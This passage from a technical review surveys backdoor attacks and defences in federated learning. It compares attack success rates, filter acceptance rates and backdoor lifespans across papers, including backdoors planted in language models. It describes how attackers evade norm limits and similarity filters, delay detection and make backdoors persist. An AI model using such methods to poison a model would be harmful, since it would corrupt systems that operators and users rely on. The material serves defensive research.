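Splitting the trigger had far less effect. When attackers could tune their training equally for both versions, splitting changed the attack success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending on how far apart the pieces were. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 100 rounds after the attack ended, the split trigger's success rate was 9.6 points lower than the complete trigger's if the pieces were close together and 16.6 points higher if they were far apart. On some small networks it was up to 56 points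 lower, but Lian and colleagues had chosen the attackers' training settings to suit the complete trigger, and most of the gap disappeared when the attackers trained for longer.

Another experiment put all four attackers into every cohort for 20 rounds, with the same expected number of malicious updates as in the 200-round attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, attackers with the complete trigger reached 92.0%, slightly more than the 87.0% they achieved over 200 rounds. But the backdoor faded faster, to 32.0% after 100 honest rounds instead of 53.2%. A test that puts every attacker into every round can therefore make a backdoor look stronger at first but less durable.

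A split attack also produces a different backdoor. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the most effective single piece worked at a median of 86% of the complete trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. If researchers test a defence only with the complete trigger, they may miss a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues looked for such cases after trying to repair the models and found none, but the repairs were generally not very successful. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model on 100 clean images lowered clean accuracy by about five points and left the backdoor's success rate at 86%. Fenaux and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning usually fails without a filter during training.

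The evidence that extra attackers matter more than the split is strong for this kind of attack, since the difference has the same direction with every seed, but it covers only pixel patterns in image classification. Lian and colleagues added the tests with separated pieces after seeing their main results, so the effect of distance needs an independent test.

### Accepted updates and the damage they do

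Lian and colleagues also tested four defences against the four attackers with random sampling. The expected number of malicious updates per run was 200 × 10 × 4/100 = 80. The table shows the results for the complete trigger on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate without a defence was 87.0%.

| Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Approximate number out of 80 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
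|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 4 | 9.4% | 84.5% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 17 | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 63.5% | 51 | 20.6% | 86.5% |
| Clipping with noise | 100% | 80 | 71.5% | 86.6% |

FLTrust accepted three times as many malicious updates as FLAME, yet the backdoor was weaker with FLTrust. An acceptance rate doesn't measure how much each accepted update changes the model.

FLTrust accepts any update with a trust score above zero, but gives low-scoring updates little weight. Suppose nine honest clients score 0.3 and an attacker scores 0.1. The attacker has 0.1/2.8, or about 3.6%, of the average, instead of the 10% it would have if all ten clients were weighted equally. FLAME gives every accepted client equal weight, so if it accepts six of ten clients and one of the six is malicious, that client has 17% of the average. With these invented weights, 51 malicious updates accepted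 by FLTrust over many rounds would have less total weight than 17 accepted by FLAME.

FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of the root update. In these tests the root data had 100 images, while a client had 500 on average. The malicious clients also made six passes over their data instead of the usual two. The root update was therefore probably much shorter than a malicious one, and rescaling would have removed most of the attack's force. Rescaling also weakens honest updates, but this did little harm here because the model had already learned the ordinary task. Lian and colleagues report how many updates FLTrust accepted but not the weights it gave them, so this explanation is inferred from the method's design.

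The damage from an accepted update also depends on the task. On MNIST, FLAME accepted about 20% of malicious updates, nearly the same share as on CIFAR-10, but the attack success rate was only 0.1%.

Multi-Krum had the best figures for both acceptance and attack success. It kept eight updates in every round and so rejected 400 over the run. About 76 of these were malicious. The other 324 or so were false rejections, 17% of the 1,920 honest updates, but clean accuracy hardly fell.

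Multi-Krum could do this well only because the attackers rarely took part in the same round. It rejects two updates per round, so it must accept at least one malicious update whenever three or more attackers take part. That happens in only about 0.3% of rounds. With all four attackers in every round, it would have accepted at least half of their updates. These results therefore show how the defences perform when the population contains several attackers, but provide little evidence of how they perform when several attackers take part in the same round.

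The attackers also did not try to evade the filters, and their longer training probably made their updates easier to recognise. Multi-Krum did far worse in the tests by Subramanian and colleagues, even with one attacker in a cohort of ten. Lian and colleagues recommend testing filters against attackers who keep their combined update unchanged while shrinking each part, as some published attacks do. Their experiment did not include such attackers.

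Acceptance rates can also depend on details of the software. In the first version of the code, the defences also processed certain running averages that the network stores alongside its trained parameters. When Lian and colleagues corrected this, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%, and the attack success rate also rose. Such details could easily lead two papers to report different acceptance rates for the same defence.

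### Attackers with different aims

Several attackers may act independently. For example, competing companies that train a shared recommendation model might each try to promote their own products. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested eight attackers, each with a different trigger and target class. The attackers did not scale their updates in the main test, and they began after the model had converged.

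| Dataset | Attack success, one attacker | Attack success, eight attackers (average) | Clean accuracy, one attacker | Clean accuracy, eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% | 52.9% | 38.3% |

On the first three datasets, the backdoors interfered with each other only a little, and most of them worked, although the eight success rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 27% to 94%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all eight backdoors failed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to learn so many tasks at once. The model also lost almost 15 points of clean accuracy, so the server still ended up with a worse model.

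The attackers interfered with each other much more when they used model replacement one after another, ten rounds apart. Each new attack largely erased the previous backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, only the last attacker's backdoor remained at the end.

The main test heavily favoured the attackers. They controlled 8 of 100 clients but took part in every round, so eight of the ten updates in each round were malicious. Random sampling would have produced an average of 0.8 malicious updates per round. The results show that several independent backdoors can coexist in one model, but not that eight independent attackers would succeed in an ordinary deployment.

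With a norm limit of 5, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 79.1%, slightly higher than without the limit. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the limit changed the averages by only a few hundredths of a point, which suggests that it was too loose to shorten many updates. Adding noise lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 56.2% but reduced clean accuracy to 41.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test any rule that compares clients with each other, and several attackers could affect such rules differently. FoolsGold looks for clients that act alike, so it may miss independent attackers. FLAME could benefit from their independence if they are a minority, because they are less likely to form a rival cluster. With eight different attackers among ten clients, it might find no majority cluster. In the version that Lian and colleagues used, FLAME then leaves the global model unchanged, which keeps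 the backdoors out but stops training. TAG judges each client separately by the class whose outputs have shifted most, so it should work equally well when attackers have different targets.

### When attackers are the majority

Suppose the clients in a round fall into two groups, one of 60 and one of 40, whose updates conflict on certain inputs. If the server sees only the updates, it can't tell which group is malicious, because either group could have sent the same updates honestly. If it assumes that most clients are honest, it can trust the group of 60. To allow for a malicious majority, it needs other information that distinguishes honest clients from attackers.

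Most clients can train on poisoned data even if every client is honest. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied language models trained by ten clients who unknowingly used poisoned data. An attacker could cause this by publishing the data or adding it to a crowd-sourced collection. The attacker controlled no client, so the compromised share was zero. When 10% of all training data was poisoned and spread over the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%.

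Zhao and colleagues also varied how many clients held poisoned data. When fewer than half did, Krum and FreqFed, a defence that compares the frequency patterns of updates, kept the attack success rate near zero. When more than half did, both defences largely failed because the updates they treated as normal carried the backdoor. Checking every client's identity would not prevent this failure.

In *FedAMM*, Gai, Wang and colleagues propose a defence meant to withstand a malicious majority without clean data. They tested it with 100 clients, 40 of which took part in each round. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for different shares of compromised clients.

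| Defence | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.3% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Krum | 6.6% | 67.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| FLAME | 5.4% | 22.0% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| FoolsGold | 2.6% | 63.7% | 43.6% | 91.2% |
| FLTrust | 82.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| FedAMM | 4.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 5.5% |

FedAMM kept the attack success rate at 1.1% on MNIST and 0.3% on Fashion-MNIST with 80% malicious clients, and at 5.1% on CIFAR-10 with 90%. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about four to six percentage points lower than with plain averaging in most tests.

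FedAMM's main idea is that attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do. The server measures the importance of each parameter in a client's model by multiplying the parameter's value by its change during the round and taking the absolute value. It then lists the client's most and least important parameters. To compare two clients, it measures how much their lists overlap and how similarly they rank the parameters they share. If two lists of 100 parameters have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

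The server reduces the models to a few dimensions and clusters them by direction. It accepts only the cluster with the lowest similarity score, then clips the accepted updates to their median norm and adds noise to the layers that changed least.

FedAMM's published formula adds up the scores of a cluster's members instead of averaging them, which favours small clusters. Suppose malicious models score 1.5 each and honest ones 1. With 8 malicious and 32 honest clients, the totals are 12 and 32, and the server would accept the attackers, whose total is lower. With 32 malicious and 8 honest clients, the totals are 48 and 8, and it would correctly accept the honest clients. FedAMM worked in tests with 20% malicious clients, so the code may use averages, or the honest clients may have formed several small clusters. Anyone who wants to use the method would need to check this first.

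Treating similar models as suspicious replaces the assumption of an honest majority with another assumption that may not hold. FedCPA, an earlier defence, compares the same kind of lists but treats similarity as a sign of honesty. Gai and colleagues say that this relationship reverses when most models are malicious. In their backdoor tests, all the attackers used the same type of trigger and did not know the defence, so they had no reason to differ. Attackers with separate triggers and targets, like those Nguyen and colleagues studied, could look much less alike.

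Gai and colleagues' own tests with another attack point to this weakness, although that attack did not plant a backdoor. When malicious clients added random noise to their updates to make the model less accurate, FedAMM did worse than FedCPA in five of six tests with 20% or 40% malicious clients, by at most 3.8 points. Gai and colleagues explain that the noisy models had too little in common for the similarity score to work.

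FedAMM may also reject many honest clients. In a test on CIFAR-10 with varying degrees of heterogeneity, nearly all the models it accepted came from honest clients, but so did about 18% of those it rejected. If 24 of the 40 clients in a round were malicious and FedAMM rejected them all, it would also have rejected about five of the 16 honest clients.

FoolsGold also treats similar updates as suspicious, but it did not stop the backdoor on CIFAR-10 when 80% of clients were malicious, and clean accuracy dropped to 59%.

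Clean data is a sounder replacement for an honest majority, but the number of attackers still matters. On MNIST, the attack success rate against FLTrust was 1.3% with 60% malicious clients, 5.7% with 70% and 98.6% with 80%. FLTrust's scores are relative weights, so many low-scoring attackers can outweigh a few honest clients. If honest clients score 0.5 and attackers 0.2, the attackers have 9% of the total weight when they are 20% of the cohort and 62% when they are 80%.

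TAG avoids this problem because it excludes suspicious clients entirely, but it was tested with at most four attackers among ten clients. Against a malicious majority, its threshold would have to exclude nearly every attacker. If 32 of 40 clients are malicious and the filter misses a quarter of them, the eight remaining attackers make up at least half of the clients whose models the server averages.

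## Scaled updates and attacks before convergence

The number of attackers determines how large an update each must send, but whether the server notices these updates depends on the honest ones in the same round. An update three times the usual length stands out when honest updates are similar but may go unnoticed when they vary widely. The backdoor then lasts only if honest clients change the model little afterwards. Scaling and timing are best treated together because the effects of both depend on the size of honest updates at the time of the attack.

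### Scaling by less than the full factor

In the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an update scaled by 100 replaces the global model completely, and their single-round attack with this factor gave the next global model a backdoor accuracy of 100%. When they repeated the attack with other factors, backdoor accuracy was also high at smaller ones, and factors above 100 did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. The norm of the malicious update grew with the factor.

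Near convergence, when honest updates cancel, a factor of 50 moves the global model halfway to the attacker's model and halves the norm of the update compared with full replacement. The backdoor evidently starts to work before the global model reaches the attacker's model, so an attacker can trade some reliability for a less conspicuous update. A smaller factor also left the submitted model more accurate on the main task, which would help it pass if the server tests each client's model. But the update can still be large, since even a factor of 20 can give it about 20 times the usual norm.

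Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the norm of the attacker's update increased with the number of backdoors. When they planted ten trigger sentences at once, all ten worked at least 90% of the time, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than a percentage point.

Several attackers can also scale their updates too much. If three clients in a round each apply the full factor, the global model moves three times as far as they intended. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that such rounds very often made the parameters blow up and stopped training, so its experiments divide the factor by the number of malicious clients in the round. Attackers who don't know how many of them the server has picked would have to guess that number.

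### One large update or many ordinary ones

A norm limit pushes the attacker towards a scaling factor of 1, which is an ordinary update from a model trained on poisoned data. Each such update has little effect, but the attacker may still achieve a lot by repeating them. Suppose the server averages ten updates, one of them malicious, and the honest ones cancel out. Each round then closes a tenth of the gap between the global model and the attacker's model. After 22 rounds, about 10% of the gap remains (0.9²² ≈ 0.1). If the server moves the model only a hundredth of the way per client, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of 2018, the same progress takes about 230 rounds. Honest clients will undo part of it, so these figures are lower limits.

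Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared scaled and unscaled attacks over 100 rounds with random sampling. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of clients and scaled their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data. With ten clients per round, that is about 10 malicious updates against 200. In word prediction, a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% required 0.01% of clients with scaling and 2.5% with poisoning alone, or about 1 malicious update against 250. (The paper's introduction gives 400 clients for poisoning, which is 0.5% and would mean about 50 updates.) Scaling therefore greatly reduces the number of malicious updates an attacker needs, but it also makes each one easy to detect.

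A criterion tuned to catch scaled updates can miss unscaled ones completely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, using heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and 200 clients, a quarter of them malicious, with ten clients per round. Their attack, EDBA, and the earlier A3FL both adjust the trigger to the model during training. The table gives attack success rates.

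| Attack | No defence | Norm limit of 3 | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data poisoning | 9% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Update scaled by 10 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Neurotoxin | 95% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| A3FL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EDBA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The norm limit and FLAME both stopped the scaled attack, but not A3FL or EDBA. Multi-Krum let the scaled updates through, which is odd because they should lie far from all the others. This is probably because it kept six of the ten updates in each round, so it had to accept a malicious one whenever five or more came from attackers. That happens in about 7% of rounds, and a single accepted update scaled to ten times its length is enough to plant the backdoor.

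Some of these figures should be read with caution. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing attacks and defences under common settings, found that A3FL's published code lets triggers take pixel values that no real image can have, and that the attack became much weaker once this was corrected. Plain poisoning also failed here even without any defence, whereas Lian and colleagues reached 87% on the same dataset with only four unscaled attackers among 100 clients. Attackers' training settings evidently matter as much as scaling does.

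Attackers who repeat their attack don't have to do so in every round. In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues had three attackers among 100 clients alternate between honest and malicious behaviour on MNIST. Five malicious rounds brought the attack success rate to about 94%, and two published detectors did not detect the attack. The malicious models were also about as similar to the previous global model as honest ones were. When clients had similar data, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for malicious models and 0.98 for honest ones. When their data were heterogeneous, it was 0.73 and 0.75.

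Zeng and colleagues call the two groups indistinguishable because a statistical test found no significant difference, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The five malicious rounds provided few models to compare. The test also compared complete models, which look alike whatever the clients did because they share a starting point. A server that compared the updates themselves might have found a difference.

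Fenaux and colleagues broke seven existing defences on CIFAR-10, and they attribute this to the same split between defences against large malicious changes and defences against small ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes gradual poisoning as a more realistic threat in practice than model replacement because it requires no special access. If that is right, testing a defence only against scaled updates omits the more important test, against gradual poisoning.

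Researchers have not agreed on which attack schedule to use. Dao and colleagues sort earlier studies into "single-shot" attacks, where the attacker takes part in one round and scales its update, "multi-shot" attacks, where all attackers take part continuously for a period, and attacks at a fixed frequency, such as one malicious client every ten rounds. They used random sampling in their main tests because they considered it the most practical option.

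### How long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor matters only if it is still in the model when someone uses it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measures a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until the backdoor's accuracy falls below 50%. In the main experiment, 8,000 clients trained a word-prediction model. The server drew ten clients per round, and one of the ten was malicious in every round of the attack. The server clipped updates at the smallest norm that did not slow honest training. The table gives lifespans for one of three sets of trigger sentences.

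| Rounds with an attacker | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 67 |
| 60 | 18 | 110 |
| 80 | 44 | 197 |
| 100 | 55 | 235 |

Attacking for more rounds makes the backdoor last longer in both columns. Raising the number of malicious rounds from 40 to 100 made the ordinary backdoor last five times as long. Neurotoxin extends the lifespan further by choosing parameters that honest updates rarely change, since these updates concentrate most of their length in a small share of the parameters. Its advantage varies, though, and with another set of trigger sentences and 100 malicious rounds, the lifespans were 159 and 173.

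Interrupting the attack and adding noise both shorten a backdoor's lifespan. With another trigger, the ordinary backdoor lasted 17 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 70. These lifespans fell to 11 and 51 rounds when the attacker took part only in every other round, and to 13 and 41 when a little noise was added to the global model. Zhang and colleagues explain that noise hurts Neurotoxin more because it reaches the parameters that honest clients leave alone.

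In the weakest attack, 40 of some 22,000 updates were malicious, which the paper describes as poisoning about 0.2% of the system. This figure understates the attacker's position because the 40 updates came in consecutive rounds, each with a malicious share of 10%. To average one malicious client per round under random sampling, an attacker would need 800 of the 8,000 clients, while the paper assumes an attacker with less than 1%. A test with 100 clients per round is closer to a real deployment. In that test, one malicious client per round (1%) for 150 rounds was enough for backdoor lifespans of 56 and 154 rounds.

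Dao and colleagues also point out that Neurotoxin's tests used the same data to plant the backdoor and to measure it. The reported lifespans may therefore overstate how long the backdoor lasts on inputs the attacker did not train on, though this should affect the comparison between the two attacks less.

Backdoors do not always fade steadily. After the single-round attack on CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw backdoor accuracy drop and then rise again. Their explanation is that the attacker finds a backdoored model close to the global one, surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest updates first push the global model out of that small region, but it has already moved in the backdoor's direction, so it often settles on a backdoored model again. Anyone who measured backdoor accuracy only in the first few rounds after an attack could wrongly conclude that the backdoor had gone.

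### Backdoors planted early

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied when they planted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor, each time using a single scaled update during the word-prediction model's 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, because honest updates at that stage add up and overwrite them. Those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time, since later honest updates mostly cancel each other out.

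The experiment used one trigger sentence in one model, but a different kind of attack gave a similar result. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, cites work by Tolpegin and colleagues in which clients trained on deliberately mislabeled data, and poisoning late in training was significantly more effective than poisoning early.

None of this protects a server from an attacker who starts in the first round and stays. The effect of the early updates does not need to last, because each new update restores the backdoor, and the last ones arrive when honest updates have become shorter. Wang, Wang and colleagues let one malicious client take part in every tenth round for the first 200 rounds, so 20 of the 2,000 updates were malicious. Without a defence, EDBA reached 96% on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and 91% on Tiny-ImageNet.

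In another test, FLAME ran throughout, while attackers took part for the first 400 rounds and were then removed. EDBA's backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 further rounds, while the backdoors from plain poisoning and Neurotoxin gradually declined. TAG is the main counterexample. It kept backdoors out even though attackers took part from the first round, but those attacks were not designed to get past it.

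Even a temporary attack can leave a lasting backdoor in a model that is still learning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model classified tweets as positive or negative. The attack began at round 150, when the model was right 63% of the time, and lasted 80 rounds. Accuracy later rose to about 75%, yet the ordinary backdoor had a lifespan of 278 rounds and Neurotoxin's had one of 416. The rule that early backdoors fade is therefore most reliable for single attacks in the very first rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also note that this fading doesn't protect people who start using a model before it has converged.

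### Honest updates early and late

Suppose every honest update has a part common to all clients and an individual part orthogonal to every other client's individual part. The server clips ten updates, one of them malicious, at 1.5 times the median norm and then averages them. The lengths of the two parts are invented for this example.

| | Early in training | Near convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Common part | 6 | 0.2 |
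| Individual part | 3 | 2 |
| Norm of an honest update | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Cosine similarity of two honest updates | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Shift caused by the nine honest clients | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Largest shift the attacker can cause | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A fixed limit on update length cannot suit both early training and the rounds near convergence. A limit of 3 works near convergence but removes more than half the length of every honest update early on. A limit of 10 leaves early updates unchanged, but near convergence it lets the attacker shift the model by 1.0 in a round, which is more than the nine honest clients shift it together.

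The adaptive limit avoids both problems, but an attacker who obeys it has the most relative influence near convergence, when backdoors last longest. The limit allows the attacker a longer shift early in training, but that shift is only 18% as long as the honest one, compared with 48% near convergence.

Rules that compare directions may even detect attacks more easily in early rounds. If a malicious client adds a push of length 3 at right angles to an otherwise honest update, its cosine similarity to honest clients is 0.73 early in training, below the usual 0.80. Near convergence, honest updates already have almost nothing in common, so low similarity no longer distinguishes a malicious one. However, real clients do not all share the same common part. Clients with unusual data learn the common patterns differently, and these differences are also large early in training, when updates are long.

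The round number is a poor guide to the size of honest updates, which also depends on the clients' learning rate. According to *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, the honest clients' learning rate in the original tests of the Chameleon attack rose from 0.001 to 0.2 over the first 500 rounds and then fell to as little as 0.0001. Honest updates in those tests would probably be small at first and largest around round 500. A backdoor planted near the end would last partly because honest clients were hardly changing the model.

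### The cost of strict thresholds in the first rounds

An operator could respond to early uncertainty by rejecting more updates, but wrongly rejecting honest ones at this stage may lower the final model's accuracy. In *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, Yan, Wang and Li (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 model with 64 clients, 12 of them per round. Each client used only part of its data until a chosen round, then all of it. If clients did not start using all their data by about round 20, the final model was clearly less accurate, however long training continued. The effect appeared with both similar and heterogeneous clients. It also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so a shrinking learning rate in later rounds cannot fully explain it.

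A filter that rejects many honest clients also deprives the model of data, so it could do similar lasting damage if it is too strict in roughly the first 20 rounds. This is an inference, since the experiment removed data from every client and included no attackers or filters. If a filter repeatedly rejected the same few clients, the model would still train on the other clients' data, and the damage might fall mainly on inputs like those of the rejected clients.

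Slow adaptation could cause the same problem. If the operator starts the limit in the adaptive clipping rule of Andrew and colleagues at a tenth of the right value, the limit needs around 25 rounds to reach that value, and clients would have to shorten their updates throughout the critical period.

Two further papers apply the idea to attacks that aim to make the model less accurate. *DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues) measures how the gradient norms of clients' models differ, and uses the result both to detect malicious clients and to recognise critical periods. The server then adapts its removal of suspected clients to the period, which is supposed to make *DeFL* tolerant of detection errors. *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that varying the number of malicious clients during training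 does more damage than keeping it fixed, and is harder to defend against. Neither result carries over directly to backdoors, because a backdoor planted in the early rounds may fade, while accuracy lost in those rounds does not recover.

### Waiting for convergence

*DeMAC* (Yang, Gu and He) proposes leaving detection off until the model has nearly converged. The server tests each global model on a validation set and records its accuracy over a window of 15 rounds for MNIST or 20 for CIFAR-10. Detection starts when no two consecutive models in the window differ in accuracy by more than a threshold, which defaults to 0.5 percentage points for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10.

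From then on, the server scores each client by the norm of the gradient in its model's last layer after the first pass over its data. Near convergence, an honest client has little left to learn, so its gradient should be small, while a client learning a backdoor should have a large one. The server removes the clients with the highest scores. This requires setting how many to remove, and Yang and colleagues assume that the number of malicious clients in each round is known.

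They also prove that scaling an update does not change its score, but the proof calculates the gradient from the unscaled model for both the scaled and the unscaled update. A server that receives only the scaled model cannot calculate this gradient, so it would have to trust a malicious client to report it honestly.

The argument for waiting until the model converges before starting detection is that backdoors from single early attacks fade anyway, and that the model took longer to converge in tests where detection ran from the start. The risk is that the server recognises convergence too late. The table shows attack success rates for a single update scaled by 30.

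| Dataset | Concentration of client data | Largest change allowed | Attack round | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2 points | 400 | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2 points | 400 | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2 points | 600 | 2.4% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.5 points | 60 | 0.7% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.5 points | 60 | 99.97% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.5 points | 60 | 99.8% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.6 points | 60 | 1.3% |

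The outcomes are nearly all or nothing, presumably because detection was either running or not. With very uneven clients, accuracy kept jumping from round to round, and detection had not started when the attack came. Raising the MNIST setting from 0.5 to 0.6 points turned a complete failure into a success. An operator could not easily find that value in advance, and an attacker who kept the model's accuracy unstable could in principle delay detection indefinitely.

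Waiting for convergence gives the server a steadier global model to compare submissions against, but honest clients' models may still differ widely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91% accurate. Over the next 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing, because their data was so uneven and their learning rate so high.

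DeMAC can also miss attackers who poison fewer images, even after detection has started. When DeMAC was tested on CIFAR-10 with a trigger split among four clients, the attack success rate was 3.5% when the attackers poisoned 30 of every 64 images and 34% when they poisoned 10. Poisoning fewer images produces a smaller gradient, which makes the client look more like an honest one.

### Thresholds that start in the first round

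The server recalculates the adaptive norm limit of Lycklama and colleagues and TAG's threshold every round. Both loosen when honest models change a lot and tighten when those models change less, so they can operate from the beginning of training.

A defence that recalculates a setting can still move it in the wrong direction. FAROS, the defence of Hu and colleagues, exaggerates the differences between updates more when the updates are closer together. If honest updates share a strong common direction early in training, FAROS would become more sensitive when rejecting honest clients may do the most harm. Hu and colleagues' results do not establish whether this happens.

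Rules that rely on history work less well at the start of training. BaFFLe's validators, for example, failed completely in one test with a history of only 11 models. A server can wait until it has enough history, but if attackers take part from the first round, the history may already include models they have influenced. An attacker who has always behaved the same way also shows no sudden change to detect.

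Detection may come too late even when it works. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried FLDetector, which tracks how consistent each client's updates are over time, and found that the backdoor entered the model before the server flagged the attackers. They suggest keeping old versions of the global model so that the server can remove a client's past influence. Their preliminary tests were encouraging, but storing the versions and recomputing the model would take a lot of storage and computation in a large system.

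Zeng and colleagues also rely on records, but start from a triggered input caught in use. The server runs that input through its stored models to find the rounds in which their behaviour shifted, then looks for clients who took part in those rounds unusually often. In the paper's tests, this identified about 80% of the attack rounds and 50% of the attackers, and removing the suspicious updates eliminated the backdoor but lowered performance by 5% to 6%. This repair does not depend on when the attack began, but it requires the server to keep every client's updates, and it comes after the backdoor has done some harm.

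### Tests that vary the starting round

Few experiments test a defence against attacks that start at different rounds. Yang and colleagues did, using attackers who sent unscaled updates in every round once the attack began. On CIFAR-10, three of the ten clients in each round were malicious. When the attack began after round 80, only DeMAC kept the attack success rate low, while Krum, the geometric median, the median of each parameter and the trimmed mean all failed. When the attack began after round 300, Krum and the geometric median also succeeded.

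This suggests that early attacks are harder to stop, but the runs appear to end at round 400, so attackers who began at round 80 had about 320 rounds and those who began at round 300 had about 100. The longer attack might have succeeded whenever it started. Yang and colleagues also loosened DeMAC's convergence test for these runs so that detection would start earlier, and they gave DeMAC the number of attackers.

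On MNIST, with four malicious clients among ten and an attack starting at round 10, every defence failed, including DeMAC. Yang and colleagues suggest that the global model was still too unstable for the defences to distinguish malicious clients from benign ones. With two malicious clients, every defence except the geometric median limited the attack, whether it began at round 10 or round 20. In these tests, the share of malicious clients mattered more than which of the two rounds the attack started in.

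More recent work has done little to fill the gap. *BackFed*, which aims to standardise testing, starts every attack after the model has converged, continues it for 300 rounds and then trains for another 300 without attackers. To test defences, Dao and colleagues start from a model taken from round 2,000 of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and add a warm-up period. A defence that relies on history presumably benefits from the warm-up, but a real server could not be sure that this period was free of attackers. A better experiment would fix the number of malicious updates and the length of the attack, change only the starting round, and measure the backdoor after the same number of honest rounds.

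### Starting from a pretrained model

Many federated systems do not start from random parameters. If the initial model has already learned the common patterns, honest updates may be small and largely cancel out from the first round, so an attacker can plant a lasting backdoor immediately. *DOPA* (2025) tests attacks in the first 50 rounds, but all of them start from a clean pretrained model, so its results apply to a converged model.

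Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, starting at round 0, and the backdoor lasted much longer than in a smaller model that they attacked at round 2,000. They attribute this to the larger model's capacity. But GPT-2 must have been pretrained, because it already predicted 28.7% of words correctly when the attack began, while the smaller model had reached only 16.7% after 2,000 rounds. Capacity, pretraining or both could explain the difference.

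Pretraining makes thresholds easier to set because the operator can expect shorter and steadier honest updates, and a fixed norm limit may suit the whole run. But it does not supply a history of honest clients, so DeMAC would still need its 15 or 20 rounds to confirm that accuracy was stable. During those rounds there would be no defence against even a single scaled update, and few honest updates would be strong enough to erase it. Pretraining also helps less if the clients' task is new to the model. Their first updates may again be long and similar, and the operator would have to measure them before choosing a limit.

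## What a test against an unrealistically strong attacker proves

Researchers who test a defence seldom vary the attackers' number, timing and knowledge separately. Many choose a single harsh setting, such as attackers who make up 40% of the participants in every round from the start, as in the hardest tests of TAG. They reason that a defence that survives these attackers should also survive the fewer and less well-placed attackers of a real deployment. Fenaux and colleagues say explicitly that a defence robust against their attacker will also withstand weaker ones, and they compare their approach with cryptography, where designers assume a nearly all-knowing opponent.

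### When the inference holds

Suppose a strong attacker can do everything a weak attacker can, and more. Write S and W for the sets of attacks available to them, so that S contains W, and r(a) for the success rate of attack a against a given defence. Then

max r(a) over W ≤ max r(a) over S

If the strong attacker's best attack fails, every attack available to a weaker attacker fails too, because the strong attacker can do anything the weaker one can. For example, an attacker with 40 clients can let 39 of them train honestly and attack with only one, and an attacker who is present from round 1 can wait until round 2,000 to attack.

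But an experiment measures r(a) for only a few attacks, which may not include the most effective one. For example, a filter might accept 1% of conspicuous malicious updates and 70% of carefully disguised ones. In each round, it would accept an average of 0.4 updates from 40 conspicuous attackers and 0.7 from a single careful attacker, so the attacker who seems weaker would get more into the model.

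The operator can also rely on the result only while keeping the settings used in the test. If Multi-Krum passes when it discards three of ten updates per round, the result doesn't cover a setting that discards fewer to keep more honest clients.

Dao and colleagues measured how much the ranking of two attacks by success rate can depend on the defence. In one attack, malicious clients sent unscaled updates whenever the server sampled them over 300 rounds. In the other, they sent scaled updates in a single round. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a fixed pixel trigger.

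| Defence | Repeated, unscaled | One round, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm limit | 48.9% | 0.0% |
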